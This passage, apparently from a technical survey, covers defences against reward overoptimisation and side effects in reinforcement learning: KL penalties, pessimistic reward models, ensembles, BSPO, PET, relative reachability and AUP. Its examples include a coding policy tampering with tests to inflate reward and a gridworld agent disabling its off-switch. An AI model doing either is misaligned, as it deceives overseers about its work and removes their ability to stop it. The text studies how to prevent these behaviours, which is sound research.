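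Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student making ordinary remarks, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. Spread over 256 tokens, 10 nats is only 0.04 per token. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total budget, and it became more common with 20 nats. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the per-token figure.

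The experiment had only three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. It also supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour that the base model readily continues, as the argument requires, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximising reward, so that step remains untested. Real base models may also be worse than the theory assumes, because people on the internet do cheat, and a model trained on their text will have learned how.

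Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models of the demonstrators that are plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If the set includes the true model, no action gets a higher probability than the demonstrators would give it. A limit on KL divergence from this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit measured from the demonstrators, and it rules out any action they would never take.

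The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the plausible models disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the system stops and asks a person for help. Under the theory's assumptions, these requests become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator at a practical scale, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, though, they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

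## Pessimism where the reward is uncertain

The KL penalty depends on how often two policies give an answer, not on whether the proxy reward for that answer is likely to be right. Pessimistic methods account for this uncertainty directly. When the evidence is consistent with several reward functions, they score each action by a low estimate of its reward, so an action scores highly only if its reward is high under nearly every plausible function.

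The two penalties can differ widely for the same answer. Suppose the coding model in the three-answer example could also write a different correct program, which the base policy produces once in a million answers. A policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base policy, but a pessimistic method would subtract nothing if every plausible reward gives the program one point. A policy that always gave an answer the base policy gives half the time would have a divergence of only about 0.7 nats, but a pessimistic method could subtract many points from that answer's reward if the preference data include few answers like it.

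A pessimistic penalty on an answer can also stay the same no matter how often the policy gives that answer, so, unlike the KL penalty, it can remove the incentive to tamper with the tests.

### Doubt and noise

More data reduce uncertainty about a reward, but not disagreement among annotators. Suppose ten annotators compare two answers and seven prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best estimate of B's lead is log(7/3) = 0.85 points, with a standard error of 0.69. If 700 of 1,000 annotators prefer B, three in ten still disagree with the majority and the estimate is still 0.85, but the standard error falls to 0.07.

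Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that shrinks as data accumulate, and aleatoric uncertainty is the noise that remains. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty therefore fades with more data, but a penalty on disagreement among annotators doesn't, and it can penalise answers merely because people's tastes differ.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward doesn't mention lava, and she tests it where there is none. The robot later encounters lava, and the shortest route to the target goes through it.

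The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) = exp(k V) / Z

Here V is the average *true* return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The constant k represents the designer's competence, and Z is the sum of exp(k V) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

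No path in the training environment crosses lava, so changing the reward for lava changes neither V nor Z. The written reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and the range of rewards it considers possible for lava stays the same. Grass was present in training, so the written reward does narrow the range for grass.

Computing Z exactly is impractical because every term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead either sample a limited set of rewards, or work out how the robot would behave in training under the written reward and treat that behaviour as k expert demonstrations.

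A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose a shortcut crosses two squares of lava and is three steps shorter than the safe path, and the robot loses a point for each step. If the reward for a lava square is equally likely to be +10, 0 or −10, the shortcut scores 23 points more than the safe path, 3 more, or 17 fewer. The shortcut is 3 points better on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it, while a robot that maximises the worst-case reward takes the safe path.

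*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several cautious rules. A planner can take the worst case in each state or over a whole trajectory, or it can compare each state's reward with the reward of some baseline features. A baseline is particularly important for rewards learned from preferences, because preferences determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to every score from one candidate reward doesn't change how it ranks answers, but its scores may become too high to ever be the worst case. In the three-answer example, the baseline is the unfinished program, which scores zero under every reward.

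Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, including some in which the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had to reason from raw observations. They also tried a case close to reward misidentification, in which two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed on some squares in the test environment. The written reward relied on one of the sensors. A robot that took the reward literally went to the squares where the sensors disagreed, while the pessimistic robot went to a target on which both agreed.

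The pessimistic robot succeeded there because such a target existed. In the toy-box example, by contrast, a robot might have to choose between a small red box and a large blue one without knowing whether size or colour matters. Each box is worthless under one hypothesis, so their worst cases are equal and a pessimistic robot has no reason to prefer either. It needs more information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot uncertain about its reward could ask for help. The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose also asks for help when its models of the demonstrators disagree.

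### Several reward models instead of one

For a language model, nobody can list all the candidate rewards. A common substitute is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models on the same preferences, usually from different random starting points, and treat disagreement between their scores as a sign of doubt. With scores r₁(a), …, rₙ(a) for an answer a, the two main rules are

minimum: R(a) = min [r₁(a), …, rₙ(a)]

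mean minus spread: R(a) = mean(a) − λ × variance(a)

Suppose three reward models all give the correct program 1 point and the unfinished program 0. The table shows how the rules treat tampering, depending on the models' scores for it.

| Scores for tampering | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 1.81 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

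In the top row, tampering and the correct program tie on the mean alone. Using the minimum breaks the tie in favour of the correct program, as does any positive penalty on the variance. Fully optimising the minimum always gives the correct program, for a true reward of 1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, optimising the minimum reduces tampering to 0.04% and gives a true reward of 0.83, compared with 14% and 0.44 for the original proxy at the same β.

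In the middle row, one model is slightly less wrong than the others, but the minimum still favours tampering. The variance is so small that λ would have to exceed 15 to reverse the ranking.

Taking the minimum score needs no tuning, but it lowers scores more as the ensemble grows. If the models' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of four scores averages about 1.0 point below the truth, and the lowest of ten about 1.5. If two answers are equally good, the one on which the models disagree more loses more points. Unusual but excellent answers are likely to lose the most.

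According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Coste and colleagues developed both rules for language models in 2023. The main conclusion of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, stated in its title, is that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They argue that all the models in an ensemble may overrate the same unfamiliar answers.

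### When every model makes the same mistake

The bottom row of the table shows this shared error. All three models score tampering at 2, so the variance is zero and neither rule subtracts anything.

Reward models that differ only in their random starting points are likely to agree because they share their data, labels and architecture. The camera-based reward model that Hwang and colleagues trained mostly followed colour instead of size, and several models trained in the same way would probably agree on the wrong cube. Different architectures or separate sets of comparisons could produce more disagreement, but not if the annotators make a systematic mistake. For example, if annotators prefer programs that appear to pass the tests, a reward model that scores tampering highly has learned their preferences correctly.

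Dai and colleagues tested ensembles of four reward models in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters relabelled 30,000 comparisons, and proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters learned from those labels. The policy was Alpaca‑7B, an open chat model. Training on the ensembles still led to overoptimisation at all three proxy sizes. Dai and colleagues attribute this to errors that the four models shared on unfamiliar answers, which became more common as training went on.

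### Adding disagreement among people

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds a source of doubt that doesn't come from the learned models. The method divides an action's estimated value by a term that grows with both kinds of uncertainty. At the settings used in most of the experiments, the formula reduces to

score = m / (1 + s₁ + s₂)

where m is the average estimate of the action's long-run value across an ensemble, s₁ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and s₂ is the standard deviation of several annotators' ratings.

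In the three-answer example, the formula can lower the score of an answer that all the models overvalue. If they all give tampering a value of 2, s₁ is zero. But if the annotators' ratings of tampering have a standard deviation of 1.5, its score falls to 2/2.5 = 0.8. The correct program scores higher, at 1, if the models and the annotators all agree about it.

When an action's estimated value is negative, the formula raises its score as uncertainty grows. An action worth −2 scores −2 with no uncertainty, but −1 with a total uncertainty of 1. Subtracting a penalty instead of dividing avoids this. Singha prefers division because it keeps positive scores positive and changes smoothly. The proof that scores never become negative covers only actions whose estimated value isn't negative.

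In the main experiment, a simulated agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Three trap squares each offered 4 points of proxy reward, although the true objective penalised them. Over the last 100 training episodes, the agent visited traps 274 times, compared with an average of 4,289.5 times for a standard algorithm, a 93.6% reduction. Three conservative algorithms that did not account for uncertainty about the reward did no better than the standard one.

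Another comparison tested the method with parts removed. The standard agent made 16.2 trap visits. Discounting by ensemble disagreement alone reduced the number to 4, discounting by annotator disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about zero. When both kinds of uncertainty were measured but not acted on, the agent made 13.5 visits.

These figures are weak evidence about real feedback, because the annotators were simulated and one of the three gave erratic ratings specifically on the traps. The experiment therefore made uncertainty high exactly where the reward was wrong. Singha explicitly assumes that the error in the reward is, on average, no larger than some increasing function of the uncertainty. Reward misidentification can break that assumption, because a model can be confidently wrong.

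The results also don't fit together well. Another table gives 10 and 141 trap visits for the same grid and stage of training. In a third, the agent's true return of −4.0 is what it would get by wandering for a full 40-step episode without reaching the goal, but its observed return of 9.1 would fit an agent that reaches the goal quickly. Singha defines the gap as the difference between the two returns, which would be 13.1, but reports 3.2. It is therefore hard to tell whether the agent learned the task or only to avoid the traps. Training with the ensemble also took two to three times as much compute.

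### Reading doubt from a single reward model

Running several large reward models is costly, so some researchers estimate uncertainty from one. The last layer of a reward model is usually linear: it multiplies a list of numbers that describe the answer, φ(a), by learned weights and adds up the results. Linear regression has a standard formula for uncertainty in such a sum. Adapted to comparisons, and leaving out a weighting for how close each choice was, it is

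u(a)² = φ(a)ᵀ (cI + Σ dⱼdⱼᵀ)⁻¹ φ(a)

Here φ(a) is measured relative to a baseline answer, dⱼ is the difference between the descriptions of the two answers in comparison j, I is the identity matrix, and c is a small positive constant. A pessimistic method scores answer a as r(a) − λu(a).

For the toy boxes, suppose the last layer receives one number for size and another for redness, and in each of 100 comparisons one box is one unit larger and one unit redder than the other. With c = 1, the uncertainty about the advantage of a box that is larger and redder is only 0.10. For a box that is larger but less red, it is 1.41, and more comparisons of the original kind never reduce it. The formula therefore gives a high uncertainty for such a box even when every model in an ensemble relies on colour.

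That only works if the last layer still represents size and redness separately. If earlier layers have merged them or discarded size, the formula has nothing to detect. Dai and colleagues mention a method of this kind, which uses only the last layer's inputs, and warn that such estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the representation itself. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short code z, then scores the code. Training maximises

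I(z; preference) − κ I(z; answer)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and κ sets the strength of the compression. The aim is to keep what predicts people's choices and drop incidental features such as length.

During policy optimisation, a penalty then applies to answers whose codes lie far from those of the base policy's answers. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

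D(a)² = (z(a) − z̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z(a) − z̄)

where z̄ and S are the mean and covariance of the base policy's codes. The covariance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies, so a large change in a feature that varies a lot costs little. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of codes. The formula has the same form as the uncertainty in the last layer, but the matrix now comes from the base policy's answers instead of from human comparisons. In practice it mixes pessimism with closeness to the base policy: new wording is free if the code stays the same, but a real change in the features that matter to people is not.

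Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT‑4 identified as exploiting the reward were outliers in this space. Miao and colleagues also use the distance to build a warning signal, which is the share of answers so far out that they would have less than a 1% chance under a normal distribution. About 1% of the base policy's answers should be this far out, so a developer has to look for a rise above that level. GPT‑4's judgements also favoured policies trained with InfoRM over those trained with a standard reward model, and adding the penalty improved them further.

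Compression doesn't obviously solve the problem of the red box. If size and colour always go together in the training data, both predict people's choices equally well, so the objective doesn't favour keeping size over colour. A code that has dropped size can't be used to detect when the two later stop going together.

### Penalising answers outside the data

Dai and colleagues' Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) looks for tokens that would be very unusual in the reward model's training data. Their reward model keeps its ability to predict the next token, which is trained on the same answers the model learns to score. Its prediction μ(token | text so far) therefore estimates how common a token is in that data after that text.

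Reinforcement learning normally estimates the value of a token as its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. BSPO changes the estimate to

value = usual estimate, if μ(token | text so far) > ε

value = a fixed minimum, otherwise

In the experiments, ε was 0.0001 and the minimum was −15. The low value also reduces the value of earlier tokens that are likely to lead to an unsupported one. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value if the policy avoids unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version, training reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. They count this as an advantage over KL penalties and ensembles, which also change the rewards for answers that the reward model scores accurately.

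To test the underlying idea, they compared the policy's answers with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. Across three training runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 74% of pairs when the policy's answers contained only supported tokens, and on 60% when they contained an unsupported one. Unsupported tokens are therefore a useful warning that the proxy may be wrong, though it was still wrong on about a quarter of the pairs without them.

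The method allows policies that a KL penalty would exclude. An answer made of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, passes the threshold at every step. Its total probability is one in 10³⁰. If the base policy assigned it that probability, a policy that always produced this answer would have a KL divergence of 69 nats from the base policy.

BSPO would not stop the tampering in the three-answer example. If the comparisons come from the base policy, 1% of their answers tamper with the tests, so even the token that starts the tampering has a probability far above 0.0001. It therefore counts as supported and keeps its inflated reward. The penalty can help only with errors outside the data. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers.

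BSPO reached the highest gold scores at all three proxy sizes and avoided the later decline. A separate experiment trained the policies on a new 7-billion-parameter reward model and used GPT‑4o in place of human judges. The table shows how often GPT‑4o preferred each policy's answers to the initial model's.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
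| Minimum over an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ensemble prevented most of the decline but added little quality, while BSPO kept improving. Values of ε from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked, but the policy improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001. The published procedure also includes a KL penalty, so these results show what support-based pessimism adds to that penalty, but not that it can replace it.

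### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that a sufficiently pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

[average score of the best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers] + c × prediction loss

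In each round, the software samples answers and uses the current reward model to pick the best of every n. It then lowers the scores of these answers relative to reference answers, which come from a policy trained to imitate the dataset. The prediction loss measures how badly the reward model predicts the human choices, and it limits how far the scores can fall. A smaller c, the weight on this loss, makes the model more pessimistic. Xu and colleagues used c = 10 and n = 64.

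In the three-answer example, the correct program appears in 63% of random pairs from the base policy, and tampering appears in 2%. Lowering the correct program's score would therefore worsen many more predictions than lowering tampering's score. Pessimism thus mainly lowers the score of the answer with little evidence behind it, without relying on disagreement within an ensemble. But if annotators often compared tampering with correct programs and preferred tampering, the prediction loss would keep tampering's score high.

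Xu and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts. Both the policy and the reward model were 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A larger language model, Qwen‑2.5‑32B‑Instruct, compared each generated summary with one written by a person.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
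| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The ordinary reward model fails badly without the KL penalty but the pessimistic one doesn't, which is good evidence that PET removed errors the policy would otherwise have exploited. The policy trained with the pessimistic reward model also moved very far from the base policy without becoming worse, so a large KL divergence isn't proof of reward hacking. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate, which suggests the two together were too cautious.

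The evidence that PET is *better* than an ordinary reward with a KL penalty is weaker. The win rates differ by 0.6 points, and over two random seeds the averages are 41.4% and 40.5%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to those of the KL-penalised policy 57.2% of the time. It preferred them to those from direct preference optimisation 51.2% of the time, which is close to a tie.

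A second task was to write positive film reviews. The language model that judged the reviews had also produced the preference labels, so the true reward was known. PET scored 96.1 out of 100 on average over two seeds, compared with 92.0 for KL-penalised training, but PET's two scores were much further apart.

The theoretical guarantee bounds how far PET's best-of-n policy can fall short of any other best-of-n policy that the dataset covers, meaning that the data constrain the rewards of its answers well enough. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. But the proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward, and the bound contains the factor (1 + exp R)², where rewards lie between −R and R. For R = 5, that factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak in practice unless the dataset is enormous. It also doesn't apply to the PPO policies in the table,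 which are not best-of-n policies.

Those policies come from one pass of training on small models, and no humans judged the summaries. PET lowers the scores of exploits that turn up among 64 samples from the base policy, but reinforcement learning can reach answers that would hardly ever appear in such a sample. Experiments with larger models and longer training would test whether the pessimistic reward is still reliable for those answers. Until independent researchers run such tests, the claim that the KL penalty is unnecessary is best limited to the two tasks that Xu and colleagues tested.

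## Penalising side effects the reward leaves out

Pessimistic methods depend on some sign that the reward may be wrong, and sometimes there is none. Suppose a robot must carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward depends only on delivering the box, so the robot can knock over the vase and still get a high reward. Inverse reward design doesn't help, because it assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind, and that environment included the vase.

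The broken vase is a side effect, since the task didn't require it and the proxy reward doesn't count it. The designer could penalise broken vases, but would then have to penalise damage to lamps, carpets and everything else in the room. A penalty on side effects avoids this list by measuring change in general. Breaking the vase rules out every later task that involves it, so an agent can detect the damage as a loss of options without being told that vases matter.

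A ban on named harms works well when designers know exactly what to avoid. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) contrasts side effects with motion planning, where the system has to avoid obstacles or a clearly defined failure state. Side effects have no comparable general definition. Bans are also absolute, so an agent that may never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, however much the omelette is worth.

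A KL penalty measures how far the policy moves from a base policy, but it doesn't measure what an action does to the world. If a coding agent's base policy often deletes old log files, deleting them adds little to the penalty, even if somebody still needs them.

### Three measures of impact

In the general form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out, the agent receives at each step

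proxy reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline. The baseline can be the state in which the agent started. It can also be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, or if it had done nothing at the latest step only.

A simple choice is to set d to 0 if the agent can still get back to the baseline and 1 if it can't. But once the agent has done one irreversible thing, further damage adds no penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

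Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes distant states count less. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

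d = (1/number of states) × Σ max[R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0]

Suppose a room has 100 possible states, all reachable from the baseline. If pushing a box to the right puts 5 of them out of reach, the penalty without discounting is 0.05. If pushing it into a corner puts 80 out of reach, the penalty is 0.8.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which represent other goals the agent might have had. For auxiliary reward i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted return the agent could still earn after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

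penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

score = proxy reward − λ × penalty / scale

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards and the agent could earn 5 under each if it did nothing now. Pushing a box into a corner lowers one value from 5 to 1 and leaves the other unchanged. The penalty is 4 and the scale is 10, so the scaled penalty is 0.4. The direct route pushes the box into the corner and earns 1, so its score is 1 − 0.4λ. A detour that changes neither value earns 0.9, so the agent takes it once λ exceeds 0.25.

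That threshold depends on which auxiliary rewards the designer includes. If we add eight more, each worth 5 and unrelated to the box, the scaled penalty drops to 0.08 and λ has to exceed 1.25.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reach a similar measure from a different direction. They assume that the agent will get another task in the same environment, starting from wherever the current task left things. The future task is to reach some goal state, which they draw at random from all possible states. The agent receives a bonus for being able to do such tasks:

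bonus = λ D × average over tasks of E[γ^max(N, N′)]

N is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's current state, and N′ is the number it would take from the baseline state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at earlier steps. Because the formula uses the larger of the two numbers, the agent gains nothing from making a task easier than it is from the baseline state. If the task is impossible from the baseline state, N′ is infinite and the bonus for it is zero whatever the agent does. In a deterministic environment, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

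### Lost options as a sign of harm

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli treat reward design as iterative. The designer writes a reward, watches what the agent does and corrects the reward, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked equipment it needs to do well under the corrected reward. Nobody knows the corrected reward in advance, so they consider the agent's ability to pursue many different goals. They assume that whatever the designer left out is harmed mostly by large changes, and that a large change alters this ability. An agent that keeps the ability close to what it would have been after inaction should then usually preserve what the designer left out, as long as inaction is an acceptable standard.

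The three-answer example shows that small changes can also be harmful. Tampering with the tests earns three points less true reward than the correct program, but if the original tests are under version control, restoring them takes a step or two. AUP deliberately penalises easily reversed changes lightly, so its penalty could easily fall short of the one-point difference needed to remove the incentive to tamper. A flattering answer from a chatbot may hardly change the agent's options. These penalties are designed for damage that is hard to undo, but a faulty reward can also encourage other kinds of harm.

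There is better evidence that large changes affect many goals at once. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards at random and found that five were enough to stop an agent from wedging a crate in a corner of a gridworld (a simulated room made of squares). If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, they would probably have needed a very large number of random rewards before one happened to protect the crate.

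The 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues included a similar room. The shortest path to the goal pushed a box into a corner, while a slightly longer one pushed it to the right. Neither push was strictly reversible, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. An agent with the all-or-nothing penalty took the short path under every baseline, while agents with relative reachability or AUP took the longer, safer one. In a 2020 test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent had to collect two coins, which disappeared on collection, without trapping two boxes. The future-tasks agent trapped neither box, but an agent rewarded for reversibility trapped both, because it had already lost that reward by collecting the coins.

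All three measures count only the agent's options, though, so they can miss a change that takes away somebody else's. Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Learned weights would make the penalty more relevant, but would also expose it to the errors in learned rewards that it is supposed to guard against.

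Some tasks can't be done without a large change. Weighing the penalty against the reward is usually meant to let the agent make such a change when the task is valuable enough, while still discouraging far more damaging ones. This works only if one value of λ suits both the task and its side effects. Suppose a task done carefully earns 0.9 and requires changes with a scaled penalty of 0.5, while a careless shortcut earns 1 and adds another 0.04 to the penalty. The agent prefers the careful version to the shortcut only when λ exceeds 2.5. But at λ = 2.5 the careful version scores −0.35, so the agent would rather do nothing.

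AUP can have this problem on any task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. If the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward afterwards, the scaled penalty for finishing is 1. In the 2019 gridworlds, where the goal was worth one point, the agent therefore never finished when λ was above 1.

### Compared with doing nothing

Each baseline can create an incentive that nobody wanted:

| Baseline | Unwanted incentive | Example |
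|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Blocking changes that others make | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| Inaction from the start | Undoing the benefit of its own work | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
| Inaction at the latest step | Ignoring damage already under way | The agent leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

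Krakovna and colleagues tested the sushi and conveyor-belt cases in 2018, with 20 runs for each combination of measure and baseline. They scored agents from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. In the sushi restaurant, agents using relative reachability or AUP scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. On the vase task, relative reachability with discounting scored 0 under inaction from the start, while every measure did well under inaction at the latest step. The researchers chose λ separately for each penalty and environment using the true performance, which a designer normally can't observe. The scores therefore show which incentives remain under a well-tuned penalty, but they are weak evidence of how well a designer would do without that knowledge.

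The agent puts the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing from the start, so the agent is penalised for every step on which the vase stays intact. If the penalty instead compares the outcome with doing nothing at the latest step, the agent is penalised only once, when it moves the vase and earns the reward, and has no reason to put it back.

That baseline can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so it would break even if the agent did nothing from then on. The standard remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state and compare the results over time, so that the agent is penalised when it lets go of the vase.

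Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show that this remedy still misses some cases. In their example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. The simulation adds a penalty for the vase as soon as the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase stays intact in the comparison, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

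Closing the door also undoes the agent's own action, so a baseline that rules out all undoing goes too far. Krakovna and colleagues favoured a baseline of inaction at the latest step in 2018, but for this reason they recommended inaction from the start in 2020. They rely on the proxy reward to discourage the agent from putting the rescued vase back. If the agent is rewarded for every step on which the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue, it loses reward by putting the vase back. They consider this a fair demand on designers because it concerns defining the task, not predicting what else might go wrong. This argument is weaker for a learned reward, which may get the task wrong as well.

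The same paper defines an agent as having an incentive to block other people's changes if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy can earn a larger total bonus than following the baseline. In deterministic environments, including a baseline in the bonus provably removes this incentive, because the agent's bonus for each task depends on γ^max(N, N′), which can't be larger than the γ^N′ that following the baseline already earns. The future-tasks agent took the sushi in every episode when its bonus had no baseline, and never took it when the bonus had one.

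This is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and still take care not to break the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it would have to compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

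Inaction may be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at the latest step leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee on the seats, which is minor by comparison. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task. Inaction from the start avoids this case, since the car would still be parked. Krakovna and colleagues add that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, even if that is unsafe, because bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause aren't its side effects.

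Doing nothing may also lead to the agent being switched off. If the penalty counts only losses, as relative reachability does, the agent can disable the off-switch without penalty, because staying on increases what it can achieve. AUP therefore counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues compared the variants in five gridworlds in 2019, using planning agents with a perfect model of the next nine steps. The full version of AUP behaved as intended in all five, including the one with the off-switch. Relative reachability did so in three. A version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch, as did one that learned without a model. However, counting gains also discourages the agent from making useful changes.

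### A larger test in SafeLife

Gridworlds are small enough for a program to compute these measures almost exactly, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so a thousand states make about a million pairs. The exact method for computing the future-tasks bonus ran out of memory in a room with three boxes. In that room, the agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode when a neural network estimated the bonus, compared with 3 without any bonus.

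*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a set of harder environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A small disturbance can spread a long way. The paper concluded that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agents earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells stood for things the designer cares about but forgot to include in the reward. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

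The environment had billions of possible states, so the researchers couldn't use random rewards defined state by state. They had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. They trained another network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. In the standard set-up, the agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. On most tasks, they did about five runs on each of four random sets of eight levels.

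The table compares AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

This is the strongest evidence for impact penalties so far, because the agent had no information that green cells mattered. Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state. The agent trained with it caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent on the second and third tasks, where the levels hardly changed on their own, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

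The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and the results varied between sets of levels. In a separate comparison of settings on the easy task, AUP's side effects under its default settings were just over half of PPO's, rather than 28%, and it earned 98% of the reward. Side effects also tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels.

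It is also unclear why the method works. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects, but in SafeLife the agent did worse with more than two. Turner and colleagues suspect that the ability to earn one reward is closely correlated with the ability to earn others, which would explain why a single auxiliary reward can be enough, but not why extra ones do harm. The agent was more cautious with λ at 0.5 than at 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. The penalty also shapes only the policy that training produces, so the agent can still break things while it learns.

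### Language-model agents

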